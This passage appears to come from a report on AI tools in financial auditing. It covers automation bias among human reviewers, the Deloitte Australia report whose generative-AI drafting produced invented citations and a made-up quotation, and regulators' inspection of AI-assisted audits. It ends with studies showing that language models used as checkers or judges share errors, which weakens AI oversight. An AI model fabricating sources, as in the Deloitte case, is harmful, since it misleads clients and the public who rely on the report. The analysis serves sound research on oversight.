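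Medicine has better evidence than auditing on whether human reviewers catch an AI tool's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. If the mammograms were equally hard, a radiologist who ignored the suggestions should have scored about the same in both cases.

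*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports on a separate simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. Compared with a baseline, correct AI advice made their decisions much more accurate, while incorrect advice made them much less accurate. Junior staff and non-specialists were more likely to agree with wrong outputs. Written or visual explanations didn't reliably help, and sometimes increased trust in a wrong answer.

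People who test AI systems also seem to edit an AI's judgments very little. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people looked for failures in generative AI, partly with an AI detector that assessed each exchange. Where the detector had flagged a failure, their category matched the detector's 96% of the time. They rated 43% of the exchanges as high or critical risk with AI assistance and 14% without it. The detector may have been right in most of these cases, so the figures don't measure error, but they show how much an AI's initial assessment can determine the final record.

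The percentages from medicine probably won't carry over to auditing. Dratsch's fake product was wrong on 30% of the later cases, far more often than a firm should tolerate in a certified tool. Auditors also have colleagues who review their work, and they often have weeks to think, while a radiologist reads an image in minutes. But the radiologists had the image in front of them, whereas auditors may have to request a document or find it in a folder of thousands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. As in medicine, experience should help auditors resist this bias but not make them immune, especially after the tool has given a run of correct answers.

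### How people can trust AI too much and too little

Two studies from August 2026 help to explain the apparent contradiction. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people adjusted their answers too little in response to AI predictions, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. But they also made less effort when the AI was confident.

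The same auditor could easily rely on a model too little in one task and too much in another. An auditor who has decided that 5% of customer debts will go unpaid may barely change that estimate even when there is good evidence for a model's estimate of 2%. Later that day, the auditor may approve a routine contract that the model has marked as clear, without forming their own view of it.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested professional radiologists and found that AI predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as if they were independent evidence, so they would have been too confident when the two agreed. An auditor who reads a model's summary before the contract can make the same mistake.

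Some of the difference between experiments may arise because auditors choose the response that takes less effort. In the study by Commerford and colleagues, accepting the AI's evidence meant telling a bank that its profits were too high, whereas accepting an AI-written working paper finishes the job. In both cases, the easier choice is to leave management's figure alone. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, an auditor could let the same misstatement through either by ignoring a correct warning that the allowance for bad debts is too low or by accepting a wrong assurance that it is high enough. Telling auditors to be more sceptical of AI would reduce the second mistake but could make the first more common.

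Human reviewers can also reject correct answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Models have improved greatly since then, so overruling them on tasks like this may now do more harm.

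### 200 working papers, four of them wrong

An AI system prepares 200 working papers for an audit, and four reach the wrong conclusion. The reviewer catches 60% of wrong papers and never objects to a correct one. On average:

4 × 0.60 = 2.4 errors caught

4 × 0.40 = 1.6 errors left

The review raises the share of approved papers that are right from 98% to about 99.2%, but the chance of catching all four errors is only 0.6⁴, or 13%. If an uncorrected paper covers the £6 million of early sales, the audit opinion may be wrong.

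The reviewer learns very little from this work. They have about an even chance of noticing no errors in the first 50 papers, which makes careful reading feel like a waste of time. A reviewer who finds two errors by the end can't tell whether the tool made two or five. Approving every paper unread would be right 98% of the time, and the audit file could look the same as if the reviewer had read them all.

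Incentives get worse as tools improve. Bastani and Cachon, whose research appears in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, find that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. A simplified version of the example gives an idea of the scale. If careful reading costs the reviewer £15 worth of extra effort per paper, and the firm pays a bonus only for errors found, the reviewer finds one in 1.2% of papers. The bonus has to be at least

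£15 / 0.012 = £1,250 per error

The amount would have to be £25,000 with a tool that gets only one paper in 1,000 wrong. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company might rationally respond by delaying advanced AI, accepting occasional failures without review, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

The last option is hard to defend in an audit. A tool that made one error in 200 papers would leave fewer mistakes without review than the original tool leaves after review. The danger is that the firm still counts the reviewer as a second safeguard after that person has stopped paying attention.

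Planting known errors would help. If the firm secretly added ten wrong papers to the 200, the reviewer would find an error in about 4% of papers, and the bonus could fall to £375. The firm would also learn how well the reviewer was doing. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would find about six of the ten, while one who catches 30% would have less than a 5% chance of finding six or more. The planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and the firm would have to remove them all before signing the opinion.

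### The Deloitte Australia report

Human review failed publicly in a 2025 consulting case. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had hired Deloitte in December 2024 to examine the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system for enforcing the conditions of welfare payments. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) calls this an independent assurance review. The work covered policy, business rules and IT, and was not a financial audit.

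DEWR published the report in July. In August a journalist told the department that an academic had found many errors in it. Rishniw (2025), a deputy secretary, passed the details to Deloitte in *Urgent response requested*. The report attributed two non-existent works to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and, apparently, a non-existent article to another author. Fortune (2025) reported that the report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and that Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, had alerted the media.

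Deloitte told the government that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code. Rishniw complained that Deloitte had apologised to the department without mentioning that AI was the cause. The firm repaid more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, CFO Dive reported.

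Deloitte's own review failed to catch the errors before the firm delivered the report. Its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, acknowledged in a letter of apology to DEWR in October that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). DEWR had also missed the errors when it published the report. An outside expert noticed them because some of the titles were unfamiliar or wrong to people who knew the field.

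Checking that a book exists takes a few minutes and no special judgment, so a careful reviewer would have caught this mistake. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. That may be true, but an audit firm could not use that defence if the invented sources were its audit evidence. One case can't show how often reviewers miss such errors, but skipping the check seems to be common in business. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* cites a McKinsey survey in which only 27% of respondents whose organisations use generative AI said that employees review all its output before use.

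### How auditors will learn to judge

Junior auditors have traditionally spent their first years on simple tests, such as comparing invoices with dispatch notes. The work is dull, but someone who has handled 500 ordinary dispatch notes is more likely to notice an unusual one. Holmstrom and Peters point out that these tasks are especially well suited to automation, and that auditors are moving from preparing work to reviewing it.

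Reviewing audit work may be a poor substitute for preparing it. In an experiment on staff auditors, Carrasco (2016) found that those who had prepared basic audit work before reviewing working papers caught more planted mechanical errors than those who only reviewed. The experiment predates generative AI and was about the growth of off-site work, but the comparison is close to the one firms now face.

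Experienced people can lose skills too. Rogelberg (2025), in *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse*, reports that doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies detected abnormalities at a lower rate once they no longer had it. Other changes in their work may explain part of the drop. Auditors need to be able to work without AI tools so they can judge whether a tool is wrong, although losing that ability might matter less for them than for doctors because their firms could keep the tools available.

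Automating first-year tasks may take years to affect audits. The people who now review juniors' work typically have about four years' experience, as did the participants in Commerford and colleagues' experiment. If firms automate most first-year tasks in 2026, the first reviewers who never did those tasks will reach that level around 2030.

Firms reply that AI takes over routine work and frees people for harder questions. George Botic, then acting chair of the PCAOB, partly agreed in December 2025. According to the law firm King & Spalding, Botic thought AI had improved risk assessment and let auditors focus on areas that need judgment, but warned that relying on it too much could weaken their scepticism. The experiment on fraud risks supports the firms' argument, since AI helped both novices and experts. In a qualitative study, Seethamraju and Hecimovic also found that audit firms were prepared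 to limit the risks by controlling how they introduce tools, matching tools to tasks and training early-career staff.

Firms have not shown that the hours saved go to harder questions. They could instead use those hours to lower fees or take on more clients, and the large study of AI hiring at US firms found slightly lower audit fees. A firm could settle this by publishing how many hours its teams spend on difficult estimates before and after adopting AI. Performing well with a tool is also different from learning. A novice who finds more fraud risks with AI this year may or may not be better at challenging it in three years, and a single-session experiment can't measure that.

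Firms could keep some of the training without giving up most of the savings. If juniors prepared 20 of the 200 working papers by hand, without seeing the AI's version, they would still learn how to do the tests. Someone senior could investigate every difference between the two versions. Across 100 similar audits, the firm would compare 2,000 papers, including about 40 that the AI got wrong. That would give it a better estimate of the tool's error rate than reviewers' corrections do.

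## How oversight boards inspect audits that used AI

If a firm's tests and reviewers miss a serious mistake by an AI tool, an oversight board's inspectors may be the last people who can catch it. They arrive after the audit opinion is public, so they have to judge work that a model did months earlier, sometimes in a version the vendor no longer offers.

### From choosing an audit to punishing a firm

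The PCAOB inspects firms that audit at least 100 public companies every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. Its 2025 inspections covered 64 audits at each of the four largest firms, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

Inspectors choose some audits at random and others because they seem risky. For each one, they pick a few areas where mistakes are likely or would matter most, such as revenue or estimates. They read the working papers on those areas and question the audit team, but they don't audit the company again. An inspector who looked at the manufacturer's revenue might never read the papers on its pensions.

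If the evidence seems insufficient, the inspectors send the firm their concern in writing, and the firm responds. The firm later gets a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it with the board. Once the report is final, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC for a review, which the SEC can refuse.

The best-known type of finding appears in Part I.A of the report and means that the firm did not have enough good evidence for its opinion when it signed. The accounts may still be right. A team that tested no December sales would have a deficiency even if the company had recorded them all correctly. So would a team that relied on an AI tool's correct answer without evidence that the tool was reliable.

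Criticism of the firm's quality management system goes in a separate part of the inspection report, and that part stays secret if the firm fixes the problem to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. According to PCAOB's *Looking to the Future*, the board regards this secrecy as an incentive to improve.

A finding carries no penalty by itself, but in serious cases the board can start disciplinary proceedings. These may end in a public censure, a fine, a ban on individual auditors or the loss of the firm's right to audit public companies.

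This process is slow. In an example from slides by PCAOB staff, inspectors review audits of 2024 accounts between April and August 2025. They aim to publish the report by the end of June 2026, and the firm has until March 2027 to fix its quality system. On that timetable, a public report on an AI tool that failed in an audit of 2026 accounts would appear around mid-2028, and the firm might not have to fix the underlying problem until 2029.

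### Judging work that nobody can repeat

An inspector who doubts an auditor's comparison of an invoice with a dispatch note can repeat it, but may be unable to reproduce one made by a language model. The vendor may have withdrawn the version the auditor used, or the firm may have changed the prompts. Even the same version can give a different answer to the same question, because models usually choose their words partly at random. *Technical Briefing*, a training document on AI and ethics, raises a similar concern that auditors may struggle to show exactly which tests they ran if their tools keep learning from data while in use.

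How much this matters depends on the output. In the earlier example, a model read the manufacturer's 400 contracts and listed 36 that let customers return goods. An inspector can check those 36 against the contracts without using the model. For the other 364, the inspector needs evidence of how much the model missed. That evidence could come from a random sample that the audit team read, or from the firm's tests of the model version the team used.

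Running a newer model on the same contracts could still be useful, although it would not repeat the test. Suppose the newer model lists 44 contracts, including eight that the original model did not list. If the inspector reads those eight and finds that six allow returns, the original model missed at least six contracts, worth £3 million.

This still doesn't settle whether the audit was deficient, because that depends on the evidence the firm had when it signed. If the team had read 80 of the 364 contracts at random, it would have had about a 22% chance of finding none of those six, so it may have done sensible work and been unlucky. If it had read none of the contracts, the audit would have been deficient even if the newer model found nothing to add.

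Inspectors can therefore manage without an exact repeat if the file shows what went into the model, what came out and which version the team used. KPMG's log of every interaction in Project Exponential is a good start, but inspectors can't tell from a log of one audit how often the agents go wrong. They need the firm's test results for that, and may also need the vendor's if the firm bought the tool. Inspectors can't get the vendor's results from a firm that never had them, and they don't inspect software vendors.

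### A sudden fall in deficiencies

The share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency has fallen sharply at the four largest US firms:

| Inspection year | All four firms | EY |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

The fall between 2024 and 2025 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post puts the odds of a fall this large at one in 14,000 for the four firms together. Its author had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, do the calculation, then checked it. If earlier trends had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%.

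The post's author suspects that the board or the SEC softened the findings. The SEC had recently cut the board's budget and replaced all but one of its members. The four reports' dates also span nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date, which may mean that some firms contested their findings. The author admits that this is speculation about a secret process.

AI agents probably don't explain the fall either. The 2025 inspections mostly covered audits of 2024 accounts, and in 2024 the largest UK firms used generative AI only for tasks such as answering staff's questions. Agents could affect later figures. Inspectors work mainly from the audit file, and language models are very good at producing complete, tidy files. If AI improves the documentation but not the evidence, the deficiency rate could fall without audits getting any better.

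Neither the FRC's AI guidance nor the PCAOB chair's case for overhauling inspections cites a deficiency or penalty based on the use of an AI tool. *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* (Barbour, 2026) notes that the FRC did not write its March 2026 guidance in response to known deficiencies. In IFIAR's international survey, regulators' findings on technology mostly concerned older forms of data analysis.

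This is weak evidence that the tools work well. Inspectors might criticise a team for testing too few sales without mentioning that software chose which ones to test. Few inspectors can have seen much work that used AI agents yet, and inspection reports on audits of 2026 accounts are more than a year away.

### What people asked the PCAOB to do

Logothetis became the PCAOB's chair in February 2026, after more than four decades as an auditor. An attempt in Congress to abolish the board had just failed. In March the board asked the public to comment on its strategic priorities, and in June it asked for comments on its plans for new standards. It had never before consulted the public at such an early stage.

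Many audit firms wanted more guidance on AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). The Texas Society of CPAs suggested a "rapid response" group to advise auditors. RSM, a mid-sized firm, asked inspectors to concentrate on auditors' judgment in critical areas instead of "documentation formalities". That request makes more sense as documentation becomes easier to produce, but judgment is harder to inspect than documentation, especially when a model may have drafted the auditor's reasoning.

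Investors were more interested in what the regulator itself would do. According to *CII Comments on PCAOB Strategic Priorities* (Lynn, 2026), the Council of Institutional Investors agreed with Jen Sisson, a member of the PCAOB's investor advisory group, that AI will change how auditors work and that the board must consider what to do differently. The council also broadly supported the group's proposal for an AI search tool that would let the public query the board's database of inspection reports.

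Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat and a critic of the board, put more weight on private equity firms buying into accounting firms. She also asked about the complex off-balance-sheet arrangements that fund investment in AI, which auditors have to audit correctly whether or not they use AI.

### The autumn agenda

The PCAOB updated its agenda in the autumn. *PCAOB updates agendas to reflect board priorities and stakeholder input* (Umesh, 2026) lists five subjects for new or revised standards: comfort letters (which auditors write for the underwriters of share and bond issues), auditor independence, fraud, breaches of law, and whether a company can stay in business.

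None of these projects is specifically about AI. The PCAOB addresses AI mainly through a research project on data and technology, which looks at how companies and auditors use new tools and how this affects audit quality. According to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, the project could lead to a new standard, guidance or only more research. The fraud project may also consider technology.

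The staff separately plan guidance on "super intelligence", apparently the board's term for AI in general. It would cover companies' use of AI in their accounts and auditors' use of it. Issuing guidance is probably quicker than changing a standard, but like the FRC's and IAASB's guides, it would add no requirements.

In another research project, which may matter more for AI, the board is asking which measures of audit quality, including ones that firms already track, would be useful to investors and inspectors. An obvious candidate would be the share of known errors that a firm's AI tools miss.

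In CFO Brew's *The PCAOB should not be “a black box,” chair says* (2026), Logothetis describes auditing as "part science and part art", and thinks the science may become automated but the art will always depend on people. This describes most firms' current plans reasonably well, but "always" is a bold forecast when AI agents already draft preliminary conclusions. The distinction is also hard to use in an inspection, because estimating how much of the £20 million that customers owe will go unpaid takes both calculation and judgment, and a model can now attempt both.

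Botic, the former acting chair who warned that AI could weaken auditors' scepticism, remains on the board. In CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025), Botic cited an MIT study that found AI use "poses a risk to critical thinking".

### Inspecting the firm's system

PCAOB Chairman Logothetis's top priority is a new approach to inspections. Logothetis argued in June that inspectors now infer too much about a firm from a small, non-statistical sample of its audits (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*). Logothetis wants them to examine mainly the firm's quality management system and to use individual audits to check whether it works in practice. The change could still mean inspecting more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026).

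The PCAOB (2026) later published the staff's slides on how this might work, stressing that the board has not approved them. Inspectors would first rate how risky each firm is. The risk factors include staff turnover, past restatements and the use of AI. For firms that the board inspects every year, the rating would change the inspection roughly as follows:

| | Lower-risk firm | Higher-risk firm |
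|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit inspections, before extra targeted ones | 10–25 | 25–60 |
| Tests of the firm's quality controls | Key controls, with a smaller sample | Key controls and others, with a larger sample |
| Reliance on the firm's own testing | Allowed, with some repetition | Not allowed |

The key controls would probably include those over AI.

This approach suits AI better than the current one. Suppose a flawed tool leaves 2% of a firm's audits without enough evidence. If inspectors choose 25 audits at random, the chance that they see none of the affected ones is

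0.98²⁵ ≈ 60%

With 64 audits it is still about 27%. Inspectors who do find one affected audit may blame the team, because one bad file looks much the same whether the cause is a careless auditor or a faulty tool. If they read the firm's test records instead, they might see within a day that nobody tested the tool on the relevant type of contract.

The weak point is the plan to rely on lower-risk firms' own testing. If a firm has tested its tool only on easy contracts, an inspector who repeats some of those tests will get the same reassuring result. Inspectors would learn more by bringing their own contracts with known return clauses and watching the firm run the tool on them. Using the same contracts at every firm would also give the board its first comparable error rates.

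Secrecy is another difficulty. Inspectors might discover that a tool used on thousands of audits misses 40% of return clauses. Because that is a fault in the firm's quality system, the public might never hear about it if the firm fixed the tool within a year. Logothetis says the aim is not to move findings into less visible parts of the reports, and under the proposal in the slides, findings on individual audits would stay public, rated on a simpler scale of severity. But the more inspectors work on systems, the more of what they learn will fall under the secrecy rule. Audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's audit, can at least ask their auditor about unpublished findings, and the auditor is free to answer.

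### Inspectors who use AI

Regulators could use AI too. A group of ten outside experts, led by the board member Christina Ho, made four recommendations to the PCAOB in May 2024. The board published them 15 months later. Bramwell (2025), in *How the PCAOB Can Promote Technology Use in Auditing*, describes them:

- Get auditors to keep their records in standard electronic formats.
- Try AI within the PCAOB, for example to assess working papers continually, and develop principles for its responsible use in audits.
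- Set up an "innovation lab" where the board, audit firms and software developers can test tools together, perhaps before the board changes its rules.
- Encourage universities to teach auditors more about data and AI.

The experts thought that the board would learn how to oversee firms that use AI by using it itself. Starling Insights' *Modernizing US PCAOB Audit Inspections* (2026) reports that the board's use of AI to support inspections is still in early pilots, and that about 90% of its registration and inspection data is in unstructured Word and Excel files. Logothetis told accountants that the board's lack of investment in technology had been a surprise, and planned to use AI to help summarise the letters from its first consultation.

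AI might eventually let inspectors screen every audit file at a firm instead of 64, and quickly find those with missing tests or conclusions that don't match the evidence. But a well-written file that reaches the wrong conclusion could easily pass, especially if a similar model had written it.

Someone would also have to check the inspectors' AI. The SEC oversees the PCAOB and can review disputed findings, but only when a firm complains. A firm has reason to challenge a deficiency that the AI wrongly reports but not to mention one that it misses, so appeals would tend to correct only the false alarms. To find missed deficiencies, inspectors would have to read a random sample of the files the AI had passed.

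The investors' search tool carries less risk than AI used in inspections, because users could check its answers against the published reports. A mistake in an inspection could leave an unsupported audit opinion uncorrected.

### The FRC's sandbox

The FRC has encouraged firms to experiment with AI without changing its rules on responsibility. PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI* includes a statement that it is "people – the firms and Responsible Individuals – who are accountable for audit quality". Responsible Individuals are the people a firm authorises to sign audit opinions.

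The FRC has also announced an Audit Tech and AI Sandbox, in which firms can test real uses of a tool and get the regulator's views. Jones, in *The risks and rewards of AI*, describes the sandbox as part of a strategy that makes the FRC an "improvement regulator", which helps firms improve as well as enforcing the rules. The FRC is also researching what stops firms from adopting technology.

A sandbox could be especially useful to smaller firms that are wary of regulators' scrutiny. It could also produce evidence that other firms can use, if the FRC publishes how often the tools were wrong. Inspectors might hesitate to criticise a tool that their colleagues helped a firm develop, but the FRC could reduce this risk by keeping inspectors separate from the staff who work on the sandbox.

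### When an auditor shares what its AI found

AI tools can find a lot that a company's managers would like to know. For example, a tool that reads every sales contract might show that one region gives much larger discounts than the others. On 16 November 2026, the FRC published guidance on when an auditor can share such findings without losing its independence. The FRC wrote it because auditors had asked for help, according to Umesh (2026) in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*.

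The guidance bans nothing and adds no new requirements. Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, lists four threats that it covers. Applied to the manufacturer, they might look like this:

- **Management.** The auditor's tool recommends every month which customers should get credit, and managers simply follow it. The auditor is then helping to run the company.
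- **Self-review.** The tool estimates that 3% of customers' debts will go unpaid, the company puts that figure in its accounts, and the auditor has to audit its own estimate.
- **Self-interest.** The auditor shows off a tool that the company lacks, and seems to be using the audit as a "basis for winning future work".
- **Familiarity.** The auditor regularly offers advice on subjects unrelated to the audit, and an informed outsider might think it has become too close to management.

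The risk is greater when the auditor did the work behind the insight for a purpose other than the audit. Auditors can still report anything the standards require, such as a weakness in the company's controls, and they don't have to write a formal analysis of every remark.

The guidance also covers giving a company access to the auditor's technology, which could weaken both the audit evidence and the auditor's independence. Suppose the manufacturer's finance team runs the auditor's anomaly detection tool before year end and corrects every error it finds. When the auditor runs the tool in January, it flags very little. The accounts have probably improved, but the errors that remain are mostly ones the tool can't detect, so the result provides much less assurance than it seems to.

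### Whether accountability is enough

Regulators often answer worries about AI by pointing out that the firm and the partner remain responsible. This rule is useful because it stops auditors from blaming the model and puts the duty on the people best placed to choose and test the tools. It also leaves them free to find the cheapest way to do so.

The incentive depends on whether anyone discovers the failure. Suppose that thorough testing of a tool would cost a firm £1 million a year and cut its yearly chance of a serious audit failure from 5% to 2%. If a failure costs the firm £50 million in fines, damages and lost clients, testing saves it an average of

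3% × £50 million = £1.5 million a year

and is worth the money. But if only half of such failures ever come to light, testing saves the firm £750,000, and a firm that cares only about its own costs won't do it. Investors still bear the losses from the other half.

Even a firm that wants to check the model may be unable to. A partner who is personally liable for the audit of the 400 contracts still can't tell from the list of 36 how many the model missed, and a larger fine wouldn't change that. The partner depends on the firm's tests, and the firm may depend on a vendor that won't share its tests. Jones reports that ICAEW thinks independent assurance over vendors' products may be hard to get in such a young market, and that it wants more clarity on how responsibility is divided between developers and audit firms.

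A firm can also recognise that an audit is risky and still fail to control it. In the Adelphia fraud of the early 2000s, the audit firm had marked the audit as high-risk and assigned a special review partner, but according to allegations Logothetis recounts, these steps did not give it effective control over the outcome. An auditor who approves an AI agent's work without the time or information to challenge it would similarly lack effective control.

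The best reply is that liability eventually gives firms a way to check their tools. A large firm that faces heavy fines can refuse to buy a tool until the vendor reveals the tool's error rates, and few vendors would want to lose a customer with tens of thousands of auditors. A firm with ten partners doesn't have that bargaining power, so a shared set of test documents with known errors, or published results from the FRC's sandbox, would probably improve its audits more than another reminder of who is accountable.

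## What happens when several checks rely on similar models

Better testing by firms and vendors would show how often each AI tool fails, but not how often several tools fail on the same item. How often this happens matters more as people use AI at more stages of the assurance chain. Recursive reliance means using AI both to do a piece of work and to check it.

### Three models read one side letter

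Suppose the manufacturer sells £5 million of machines to a distributor in December. The contract describes the sale as final, but a side letter signed the same day makes payment due "upon onward placement" of the machines. This means the distributor owes nothing until it finds buyers, so the manufacturer probably shouldn't count the sale yet.

The manufacturer's finance team uses a language model to read the papers and draft a memo on when to record the revenue. The model treats the odd phrase as a detail about payment dates, so the memo puts the sale in December. The audit team's contract tool, which runs on a newer version of the same model, interprets the letter the same way and gives the contract a low risk score. The engagement quality reviewer then asks a third model, from a different vendor, whether the memo's conclusion follows from the documents, and gets a yes. The audit file now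 shows three matching readings, although nobody has read the side letter closely.

This case is hypothetical, but many companies already use AI for the first step. A survey commissioned by the FRC ran from February to April 2026 and covered 103 people involved in corporate reporting. According to the FRC's *AI in corporate reporting* (2026), 39% of respondents' organisations used generative AI in reporting and another 31% were piloting it. Among the 70 that used or piloted it, 61% drafted narrative sections with it, 29% drafted accounting memos and 23% did calculations for disclosures. Use in the financial statements is still limited, according to *Corporate reporting remains human-led amid growing adoption of artificial intelligence* (FRC, 2026).

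The FRC's *The use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Corporate Reporting* describes how one of 39 interviewees used Microsoft's Copilot to compare draft disclosures with several auditors' checklists. This probably removes a lot of errors before the auditor arrives. But a language model given the checklists has already missed the errors that remain, so a similar model on the auditor's side may well miss them too.

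An auditor who asks which model the company used may not get a reliable answer. Only about a fifth of the organisations using or piloting generative AI had discussed it with their external auditors. About a quarter of users worked with public tools as well as the company's own. Senior staff reported much less AI drafting than junior staff, so a finance director could give the auditor a wrong answer in good faith.

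The large audit firms buy AI from a few suppliers. KPMG announced in 2023 that it would spend $2 billion on Microsoft's cloud and AI services. PwC agreed in 2024 to become the largest business customer of OpenAI, whose models Microsoft also uses in Copilot. Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would offer Anthropic's Claude to its 470,000 staff. These firm-wide deals don't show which model auditors use to read contracts, but they make it likely that some companies use the same models as their auditors.

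Software developers face a similar problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a cycle in which generative models write code, defend it and test it. If the models are similar, those defending and testing the code are likely to miss the same flaws as the model that wrote it.

### Thirty missed errors instead of one

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, an error gets past all three with probability

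0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

or one error in a thousand.

Engineers have a simple way to allow for shared causes. The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which disables every similar component at once. Karl Fleming introduced it in the 1970s, and it is still the default in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). With a beta factor of 30%, each check misses 3% of errors for the shared reason and about 7% for reasons of its own. An error gets past all three with probability

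3% + (7% × 7% × 7%) ≈ 3%

The table shows how many of 1,000 errors would survive different sets of checks.

| Checks | Misses unrelated | 30% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 10 | 35 |
| Three | 1 | 30 |
| Four | 0.1 | 30 |
| Three, plus an unrelated check that misses half of what reaches it | 0.5 | 15 |

When three checks miss errors for the same reason, a fourth check of the same kind finds almost none of the errors they missed, even though it catches 90% of errors on its own. Adding a much weaker check that fails for different reasons halves the number of missed errors. A firm that compared these two checks by their individual test results would choose the less useful one.

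The shared part can be small and still matter. If only 1% of each check's misses had a shared cause, the three checks together would still miss about twice as many errors as if their misses were unrelated. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which discusses protection systems at a particle accelerator, likewise notes that even a small common cause can account for most of the remaining risk when each barrier rarely fails on its own.

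For physical equipment, 30% would be a pessimistic assumption. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes a scoring method for nuclear plants in which beta factors range from 0.1% to 30%, and only equipment graded worst on every criterion gets 30%. Whether 30% is pessimistic for language models depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

### A better control that calls for more testing

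The audit risk model multiplies inherent risk, control risk and detection risk, so it has the same weakness. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two checks whose errors may be related. If the checks miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of errors, both miss

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is zero if the misses are unrelated, which leaves the simple product that auditors use.

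In the earlier example, the manufacturer's matching control had a control risk of 50%, and the auditor could accept a detection risk of 10% to keep audit risk at 5%. Suppose the company replaces that control with an AI model that misses only 20% of misstatements. The audit risk model now allows a detection risk of 25%, because 20% × 25% is still 5%, and the auditor cuts back on testing. But the auditor's tool uses a similar model, and the correlation is 0.3. Both miss

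5% + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.433 ≈ 10%

of misstatements, twice the target. The auditor's procedures miss a quarter of misstatements in general, but about half of those that the company's model has let through.

To get back to 5%, the auditor would have to reduce detection risk to about 8%, which is stricter than the 10% that was enough when the company had the worse control. The better control still helps the company because fewer errors reach the accounts, but it doesn't justify less work by an auditor with a similar tool.

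### How often models make the same mistakes

Two studies from 2025 found that models share many of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. The first covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the second covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, against 13% by chance, and 60% of the time on the second, against 33% by chance.

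Two models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same developer or if both were more accurate. On the smaller leaderboard, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points to the rate of agreement, and both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13. On the larger leaderboard, the two effects were similar in size.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This overrated models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because their wrong answers were marked correct when they matched mistakes in the key. An audit tool that checks a company's memo by working out its own answer could likewise accept a mistake in the memo if it makes the same one.

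Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond the chance overlap expected from their accuracy. They had nine models judge other models' written answers to hard questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The link was weaker but still significant after they controlled for the judged models' accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

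The 60% figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a beta factor. Gorbett and colleagues measured something closer to what an auditor needs. They gave true and false claims to pairs drawn from 15 openly available models and found that both models accepted 13% of the false claims. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.25. This is close to the correlation of about 0.28 between two checks that each miss 10% of errors and have a beta factor of 30%. A beta factor of 30% therefore looks reasonable for language models, even though it is the worst case for nuclear equipment.

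Larger groups of models do little better than pairs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. This is a simple version of asking whether a memo's conclusion follows from a contract. In the main test the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

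9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

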